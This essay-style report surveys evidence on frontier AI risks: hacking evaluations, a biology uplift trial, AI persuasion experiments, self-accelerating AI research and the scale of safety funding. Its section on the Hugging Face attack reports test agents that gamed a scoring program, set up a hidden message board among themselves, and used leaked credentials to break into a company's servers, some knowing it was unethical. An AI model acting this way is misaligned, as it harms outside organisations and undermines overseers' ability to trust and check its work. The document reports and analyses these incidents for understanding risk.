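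The best argument against alarm is that the simulated networks were easy targets. They had no staff watching for intruders and little defensive software, and there was no penalty for triggering security alerts. AISI also gave the models access to the network at the start. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside, but that it was not known whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Defenders can use the models too, and some have reported significant advances in finding weaknesses.

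Defenders need time to fix the flaws they find, and restricting access to the strongest models gives them only some of that time. AISI found that a leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was 4 to 7 months behind the strongest models at hacking. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for such models released between January and September 2025.

OpenAI rates its models by level of danger, and a higher rating requires stricter safeguards. It first treated a new model as "High" for hacking in February 2026, as a precaution, and in September it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the next level up. A developer can give such a rating because it can't rule out the danger, so the change is consistent with AISI's trend but isn't a second measurement of it.

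### Help with biological weapons

A model learns biology from the textbooks and research papers in its training text. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry on AISI's question sets. AISI reports that frontier models have far surpassed these experts in biology and are catching up quickly in chemistry. It cautions that a model needs much more than knowledge to match the help a trained researcher gives in a laboratory.

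The fear is that a model could give someone who wants to make a dangerous virus the expertise they lack. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this in a laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone, for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

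One randomly assigned group could use only the internet, with language models blocked, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the usual filters for dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was the share of people who completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Language models made no detectable difference to this share, which was 5.2% with them (4 of 77 people) and 6.6% without them (5 of 76).

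The models may have helped with parts of the work. Of the people with models, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked progress through 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to a model multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A model might therefore lower a novice's chance of success somewhat or more than double it.

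The range is wide because hardly anyone completed the core tasks. The researchers designed the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group would do so. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It therefore can't show that the models were useless, though it makes a very large average benefit unlikely.

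The problems people had with the models are more informative than the averages. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not have known enough to notice. Two in five participants never showed a model a picture of their work, and heavy users did no better at growing cells than light users. Participants with and without models both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Between weeks two and eight, those with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

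The trial was easier than a real attempt because the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks. Somebody acting alone would have to find the equipment and join the steps together. But the models date from mid-2025, and participants had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks or so. The length of software tasks that models can complete has doubled several times since then. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

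The trial need not contradict OpenAI's decision in 2025 to raise its rating of the danger from such weapons to high. The trial estimates the average benefit to a novice, while the company has to decide about safeguards before anyone can measure that benefit well. Leaving out a necessary safeguard could contribute to an epidemic, which is worse than inconveniencing biology students with an unnecessary one. A cautious company can therefore reasonably act on a range that reaches 2.62, although it can't present that range as proof of danger. OpenAI defines high risk in terms of "meaningful" help, and Hong and colleagues point out that there is no agreement on how much help that is.

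### Changing people's minds

A language model's training text contains arguments on every side of most public questions, and later training favours answers that people like. Both should make the model persuasive. It also writes far faster than any person.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a partner who tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics, and the changes in agreement below are relative to that group.

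| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the human debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many later spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 275 individual persuaders with the AI average and found nobody who was demonstrably better.

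In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

The AI was more persuasive mainly because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of humans and models, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no bearing on whether participants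 felt lied to. That may be the most worrying result in the paper, because a persuader who needs many claims, but not true ones, has little reason to check them.

But the effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the policies again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers gave participants a second £1 bonus about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, they found no remaining effect on donations.

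A shift of 1.9 points could matter in a close referendum, but only if a large part of the public had such a conversation. The participants were paid, whereas a campaign would have to get people to talk to its chatbot for a quarter of an hour without that incentive. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people a message reaches usually varies far more than how persuasive it is. Their persuaders were also strangers working in text, so a friend or a doorstep canvasser might do better. It is still unknown whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

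### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents can also do damage by taking steps nobody asked for. One cause is reward hacking, the learned cheating for high scores that Christiano described. Another is that developers train agents to keep going when a task is hard and to cooperate with other agents, both of which customers want.

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two models could attack software. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, and the other was a research model that the company did not plan to release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a flag as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, a closed environment without direct internet access. It switched off the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability.

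Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model has ever solved 198 of them, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents with impossible tasks found they could leave notes for one another on a shared software package server. About 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything.

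The agents assumed in their written reasoning that the scoring program would also read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to deceive it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never added such a check, and the agents could have passed by simply submitting the flags.

Some of them looked for a way round this imaginary check at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Agents found login details that users had left exposed online, and on 11 July they got into the company's working servers. About 700 agents took part. By 13 July they had administrator-level access to parts of the infrastructure and had copied credentials, some private data and four private code repositories.

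Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The company announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July.

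OpenAI could have found out sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. Agents in training had been leaving one another notes since May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the package server had failed, they discovered that agents had taken it over. OpenAI closed the routes it knew of and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, the day before the new message board appeared.

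The two investigations disagree about the agents' motives, meaning the reasons the agents wrote down before acting. OpenAI's report says the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, since many had already decided that their task had no solution. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of METR's three investigators, agrees that this was the most common reason but adds that some agents did look for solutions. The difference matters for safety because an agent that learns to fool the scoring program undermines people's ability to check its work, whereas stealing an answer spoils one test result.

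Neither investigation found that the agents set out to do damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", Fortune (2026) reported. This is not very reassuring, since METR found reasoning in which agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined anyway. Over 90% of the 533 agents already using the message board quickly took part. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined also contained falsified records of commands. These were all small, obvious trials aimed at the scoring program, and Greenblatt found few signs that the agents were trying to deceive people.

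OpenAI describes the attack as an "outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. A sceptic could add that the agents had been told to hack and only attacked the wrong target. But OpenAI's own review of training suggests that the causes were less rare than the outcome. During training runs that contributed to the research model, agents had increasingly probed systems outside the task and engaged in the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, and some of this behaviour had earned rewards. The company also concedes that it can hardly ensure that every task has a proper solution at the scale of its training.

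Whether customers were ever at risk is also disputed. OpenAI reports that the instructions and software around its products can make such break-ins over a hundred times less likely, and that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These results are preliminary and come from the company itself, and METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well safeguards work. The safeguards also offer little protection against a repeat of the July incident, because developers switch them off in this kind of test, often on models stronger than any they sell.

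METR's inquiry had limits too. OpenAI set its scope and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. The investigators could not read over a thousand enormous transcripts themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for much of the work. They admit they can't rule out misleading analysis. They also did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

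Anthropic disclosed the same month that its own models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured security tests. Meta and Google have made similar disclosures about their agents. METR adds that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards, so OpenAI's training can't be the whole explanation.

### From test results to harm

Hacking is the only one of these abilities with substantial evidence of high test scores, real-world use and harm to people. A model can score highly on a test without the other two. The attack on Hugging Face partly answers the objection that AISI's networks had no defenders, because Hugging Face was a working company that detected the intruders and removed them. The harm was limited. Hugging Face lost private data and had to replace stolen credentials, while OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

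The persuasion experiments changed people's opinions and raised real money for charity, so their evidence goes beyond benchmark scores. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to talk with the public. These reports show that AI is being used this way, but not that it has changed anyone's vote.

The evidence on biology consists of high scores on written questions and one laboratory trial, which tested older models and had a null main result. None of this documents any harm, so it does not support the third premise if that premise means a model has already helped someone make a biological weapon. Whether a future model might do so remains an open question. An accident on the scale of the Hugging Face attack could answer it, but would do far more harm.

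## Can language models speed up their own development?

A model becomes good at hacking largely because it becomes good at programming, which is also a large part of the work of building the next model. A language model can write training code for its successor, start the experiments and summarise the results. AlexNet could only label photographs, and people designed and programmed the networks that replaced it. If better models speed up AI research, abilities could grow faster than they already do, and safety research would have less time to catch up.

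Earlier machine learning offers a partial exception. From 2016, Google researchers trained a neural network to propose designs for image classifiers. Software built and trained each classifier, then rewarded the network according to the classifier's accuracy. Some of the designs rivalled the best human ones. But people chose the building blocks, and the classifiers couldn't design anything themselves, so a better classifier didn't improve the next search for designs.

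Language models can take part in the search for better models. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several systems that work this way. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program and an automatic test scores them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents modify their own code, and the system keeps the versions that do well on programming tests, although some parts of the search process stay fixed.

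Researchers call the general idea recursive self-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the process can involve many agents, people and automatic tests, and doesn't need one program to rewrite itself. But each round of improvement must add to the capacity for the next. A company can use more AI in its research every month without meeting that condition.

### The parts that stay slow

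Suppose AI makes a share f of research work s times faster and leaves the rest alone. The speed-up of the whole, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law, is

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f / s]

If coding takes 30% of research time and becomes ten times faster, research as a whole becomes only 1 / (0.7 + 0.03), or about 1.4, times faster. Making coding instant would help only slightly more, because the other 70% would still take just as long.

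| Share of research that AI speeds up | Speed-up if that share goes ten times faster | Speed-up if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Most of the possible gain therefore comes from automating the last few tasks, which are likely to be the hardest. At Anthropic, for example, engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If coding used to take 30% of the engineers' time, an eightfold gain in coding would speed up their work overall by a factor of less than 1.4, even if every extra line were useful.

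The formula can also underestimate the gain because it holds researchers' mix of work constant. When code takes less effort to write, they may try ideas that were not worth the effort before. OpenAI reported that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since it began counting in January 2025, though they also had much more computing power. Agents had also taken over some of the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments.

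### When the loop would sustain itself

Research that runs 1.4 times as fast produces each new model sooner, but it keeps accelerating only if each improvement adds enough research ability to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a condition that others can test. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so that when efficiency doubles, the same ability costs half the compute. Let E be the percentage by which the rate of new improvement rises when efficiency rises by 1%, with the number of researchers and chips held constant. If E stays the same, then

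time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1 − E)

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. With E = 0.8, the next two take 13.8 and 15.8 months, and progress peters out. With E = 1, every doubling takes 12 months. With E = 1.2, the next two take 10.4 and 9.1 months, and the acceleration sustains itself. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found values of E well below 1, which is why steady progress there has needed ever more researchers. AI might differ because better algorithms produce better models, and those models can do research.

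To estimate whether this is happening, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition as a product of three numbers:

r × u × c > 1

The return to research, r, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They assume that both have roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. The variable u is the proportional gain in research effort when a model rises by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and c is the number of points gained when efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). They put c at 6.5, so the loop sustains itself if u is above 1/6.5, which means that each point must add more than about 15% to research effort.

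They could find almost no direct evidence on u, so they made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. In 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. That gives

u ≈ ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09

or 9% per point, so the loop is a little over half as strong as it would have to be.

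The fourfold gain is self-reported by staff, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The value of r is also uncertain. Published estimates of yearly algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold for pretraining small models to tenfold for all stages of training together. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort still triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% estimate of u. A twofold gain in productivity would put u at 4%, below either threshold. It is therefore plausible that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but choosing different published numbers can reverse that conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues also expect u to rise, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

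### Scarce chips and slow experiments

However many ideas AI agents propose, they have to share a limited supply of chips to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Agents also need chips to run on. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, which leaves a smaller share for the experiments those agents propose.

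The effects of OpenAI's own restrictions suggest that chips are scarce. In August, OpenAI required work on Astra to move to more secure environments, and within a week the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. A company with chips to spare probably would not have found new uses for them so quickly.

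Researchers can save chips by testing ideas on small models, but many of the best past improvements helped large models much more than small ones. An agent that tests only on small models may miss them. Nobody has settled how far clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and one attempt to estimate this from changes in relative prices was inconclusive. Revenue from more capable models also pays for more chips, but Cunningham and colleagues expect that loop to be slower. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first quarter of 2026.

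Progress may also come in spurts. If a program uses a chip at 50% efficiency, an agent can at most double the program's speed. And if a model's cost comes from two processes and AI improves only one of them, the other soon accounts for nearly all of the cost.

The time each round of the loop takes also limits growth. In the example with E = 1.2, the doubling times add up to about 93 months, so efficiency would become infinite in under eight years. The last doublings would take less than a second each, and no laboratory can design, train and test a model that quickly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that such runaway growth requires the time per round to shrink rapidly towards zero, and that it is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Growth could still be faster than exponential if rounds did not shorten this way. If each round includes a three-month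 training run, there are at most four rounds a year, which would still be alarming if each brought a large improvement.

### What the companies report

Public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI research, as Anthropic noted in *When AI builds itself*, so the evidence has to come from inside the laboratories. The companies report most of it themselves, and they have products to sell and choose what to measure.

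In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The company examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At the lowest level AI plays no part, and at the highest it works with no person involved. One level below the highest, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. None of the work measured reached the highest level. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude either led or "collaborated" in more than 90% of the work, where collaborating means doing large chunks under close direction.

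A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is striking, but the index doesn't measure time saved. If it did, and AI-led work took no human time, that 26% would give research a speedup of 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35 times. If the work on which Claude collaborated, roughly another 64%, also went twice as fast, the total speedup would be 1 / (0.10 + 0.32), or about 2.4 times. The second figure depends heavily on the assumption that collaboration doubles speed.

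OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that does clearly specified research tasks for a human supervisor, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed. OpenAI later estimated that agents succeeded at only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning about the acceleration at the same time as the announcement and called for companies to slow down voluntarily.

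OpenAI also counted how long agents ran. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, whereas before June the agents' total running time was less than the time people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents but doesn't show how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach counts as much as one that solves the problem in that time.

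OpenAI's other figures suggest that the agents still depend on people. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out those with uncertain outcomes.

Naam's finding that the 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents had grown only slowly matters here because failed attempts waste researchers' time. Suppose a job takes a researcher six hours, and briefing an agent and checking its work takes her one. If the agent fails, she does the job herself. At a 35% success rate, she spends 1 + 0.65 × 6 = 4.9 hours on average and works only 1.2 times as fast. At 80%, she would spend 2.2 hours and work 2.7 times as fast. Agents that can do harder jobs but remain unreliable therefore speed up research much less than the longest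 jobs they complete would suggest.

The most direct evidence would be the pace of progress itself. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of that pace. METR estimated in October that the scores of Anthropic's models were rising about twice as fast as before, but the estimate was imprecise enough that both findings could be right. Even a real doubling could have another cause. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos's jump might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic can't sustain.

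METR (2026), an outside reviewer, judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR considered the sample too small and objected to how the questions were framed. METR also pointed out that the report left out the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. Such an acceleration would matter even if the process never became self-sustaining, because a laboratory doing research twice as fast would leave safety researchers half as much time between models.

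### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues, who work outside the companies, tested agents on research questions from two unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers were unpublished, an agent could not look up the findings. One question was about how far developers can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables is given data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 to spend on running the model and a separate budget for experiments. The original authors then graded its papers as they would a conference submission.

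They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including literature reviews, hundreds of experiments and repairs to crashing machines. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The agents showed poor judgement. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but the agents discarded them after small, weak tests. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The AI reviewer they consulted never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when it was run on one of the questions.

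Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and already preferred certain answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues also tested no model released after July 2026. Training may fix the weakness, because a reviewer that reliably recognises poor research could supply the score for reinforcement learning. But both papers were bad, so nobody could tell whether the AI reviewer recognised poor work or rejected everything.

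Anthropic's own comparison of Claude with human researchers was more favorable to the models. Mythos Preview made better research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This result doesn't contradict the rejections, because making a good decision at one point in a project is easier than steering the project for six days.

The answer also depends on how much of frontier AI research resembles a NeurIPS paper. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that much of what AI researchers do breaks down into tasks of a few hours, which models can increasingly handle. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much progress depends on answering open questions and how much on raising a known score. Agents have already beaten human experts at the latter in several tests. If raising known scores is enough, agents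 could speed up AI research without writing good papers.

Such an acceleration might be narrow, however. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely in the near term to advance rapidly in software and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, than in everything at once. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* goes further, arguing that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most jobs. Faster AI research wouldn't produce that data, such as records of how experienced managers settle disputes. But a program can check whether a hacking attempt has succeeded, so even a narrow acceleration would probably include hacking, the ability that has already done the most damage.

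## How much research goes into safety?

Faster AI research would leave safety researchers less time to study each new model, so their numbers and resources would matter more. People who believe safety is falling behind often compare the effort spent on it with the effort spent on the rest of AI research. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, for example, estimated that 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. Papers, staff and money are fairly easy to count, but the totals depend heavily on which work is classed as safety.

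### Papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, uses software to pick out AI safety papers from a very large collection of scholarly articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety papers from 2018 to 2023. Output roughly quadrupled over those years, but the rest of AI research was growing too, and safety made up only about 2% of all AI research.

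ETO has since published tables for 2019 to 2024, without an overall share. They list 11,829 safety articles with an American author, or 21% of all safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts articles on AI in medicine at nearly 200,000, or roughly 10% of AI research. Together these figures give an estimate:

safety articles: 11,829 / 0.21 ≈ 56,000

all AI articles: 200,000 / 0.10 = 2,000,000

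safety's share: 56,000 / 2,000,000 ≈ 3%

The rise from 2% to 3% may reflect a change in the data. In the older edition, 30% of the 45,000 articles, or about 13,500, had American authors. The newer edition replaced 2018 with 2024, which should have raised that number because output was growing, but it fell to 11,829. Between the two editions, ETO had revised its records of where authors work.

ETO defines safety research as work on "ensuring that AI systems effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects". Papers on how a self-driving car performs with a dirty camera or on bias in a hiring program can qualify, but most policy research does not. Semafor reported in 2024 that some people in the field objected to broadening "safety" beyond catastrophic risks, while others welcomed it. Someone who worries only about AI agents escaping human control would count far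 fewer papers.

A narrower definition produces a very different trend. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences, papers on misalignment, misuse and the safety of frontier models have become much more common:

| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
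| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

A language model sorted these papers by title and abstract, so the borderline cases are uncertain, but sorting errors can't plausibly explain a 25-fold rise. The share is higher than ETO's despite the narrower definition, probably because ETO's total includes many papers that apply AI to fields such as medicine.

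Conference papers cover safety topics unevenly. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 28% are about interpretability. Tests for dangerous abilities, monitoring, and control (methods for keeping a model in check even if it is misaligned) together account for 5%. Much of the work on those three subjects appears in reports and blog posts, which a count of conference papers leaves out.

### People and money

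About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on policy and other non-technical work. The estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. These numbers come from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and a good deal of guesswork. They cover only dedicated teams, so they leave out an engineer at a developer who spends one day a week on safeguards. Part of the growth is due to better counting, since the later estimate included more organisations. OpenAI alone grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, five times the number of technical safety researchers that year, though many of its employees sell or support products.

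Philanthropic money has grown faster than staff. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025.

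Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, lists the main funders:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
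| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |

The columns add up to about $570 million and $1.85 billion. Both totals are rough, because Manifund relies on best guesses and counts some money twice when one funder gives to another. Even Coefficient Giving's past spending depends on what is counted. It reports $351 million for 2025, while Manifund gets $409 million by adding up two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general.

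The OpenAI Foundation's contribution is the least certain. In March 2026 the foundation, which controls OpenAI, pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year, but the money is also for medical research and for work on AI's effects on jobs and children's mental health (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026). In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", the programme that includes model safety, but by November it had not published a list of them.

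Public and corporate money often goes into the same fund. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which supports independent research with grants of £50,000 to £1 million. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI's contribution brought the fund to more than £27 million, or about $34 million. Anthropic, Microsoft and several foundations also support it. In October 2026 Nvidia promised computing power worth $250 million over five years to British researchers who study the safety and security of agents, which is more than the Alignment Project's whole budget.

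Spending on capabilities is far larger. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, said in July 2026 that AI investment that year was on track to exceed the yearly output of a top-30 national economy (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The thirtieth-largest economy produces over $400 billion a year, so $1.85 billion in donations would be less than half a per cent of that. The comparison is unfair, though, because much of the investment pays for data centres that serve customers, and the donations leave out what developers spend on their own safety teams. A fair ratio would compare spending on safety research with spending on capabilities research inside each company.

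### A third of the budget and a fifth of the chips

In October 2023, in the first version of their paper on managing AI risks, Bengio and colleagues asked public funders and large technology companies to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". They gave no calculation for the figure, which is easier to read as a demand for rough parity than as an estimate of what the work costs. Their list of neglected problems includes deceptive models, opaque networks, bias and unpredictable behaviour in new situations, so a company that wanted to reach a third on paper could count a good deal of ordinary product testing.

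OpenAI had made a more specific promise that July, when it committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to a new team called Superalignment. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI disbanded it less than a year later, after both of the team's leaders had resigned.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said that the team never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One source said nobody ever explained to the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first with most of the total at the end. Tech Brew reports that a later New Yorker investigation put the team's actual share at around 1–2%, on the oldest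 hardware.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and departing staff may have had grievances. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model, and they put more weight on testing models in development than on theoretical methods for future ones. If safety work is part of developing each product, outsiders will struggle to tell what share of computing power it gets.

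Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share of the company's computing supply would have shrunk, because the promise was based on the chips of July 2023. Suppose it meant 5% of that stock each year, and the company's supply doubled annually. By the start of the fourth year, the supply would be eight times as large, and the team's share would be 5% / 8, or about 0.6%. To keep pace with capabilities, a pledge has to be tied to current spending.

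The 2026 Singapore Consensus sets priorities for safety research but no target for its amount. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. Bengio and colleagues prioritise preventing misuse and developing safeguards for open-weight models, whose protections users can remove after downloading them. They also want tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. The 2026 edition adds a section on societal resilience, meaning preparation for the failures that prevention doesn't stop. Several of these priorities fall in the areas with few conference papers, which suggests that the distribution of safety research may matter as much as its total.

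### Benchmarks that reward any better model

Safety research is difficult to count because the same work can improve both safety and capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests but also makes it helpful enough to sell. Improving a model's capability can also make it safer, since a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, though it may do more harm if someone misuses it.

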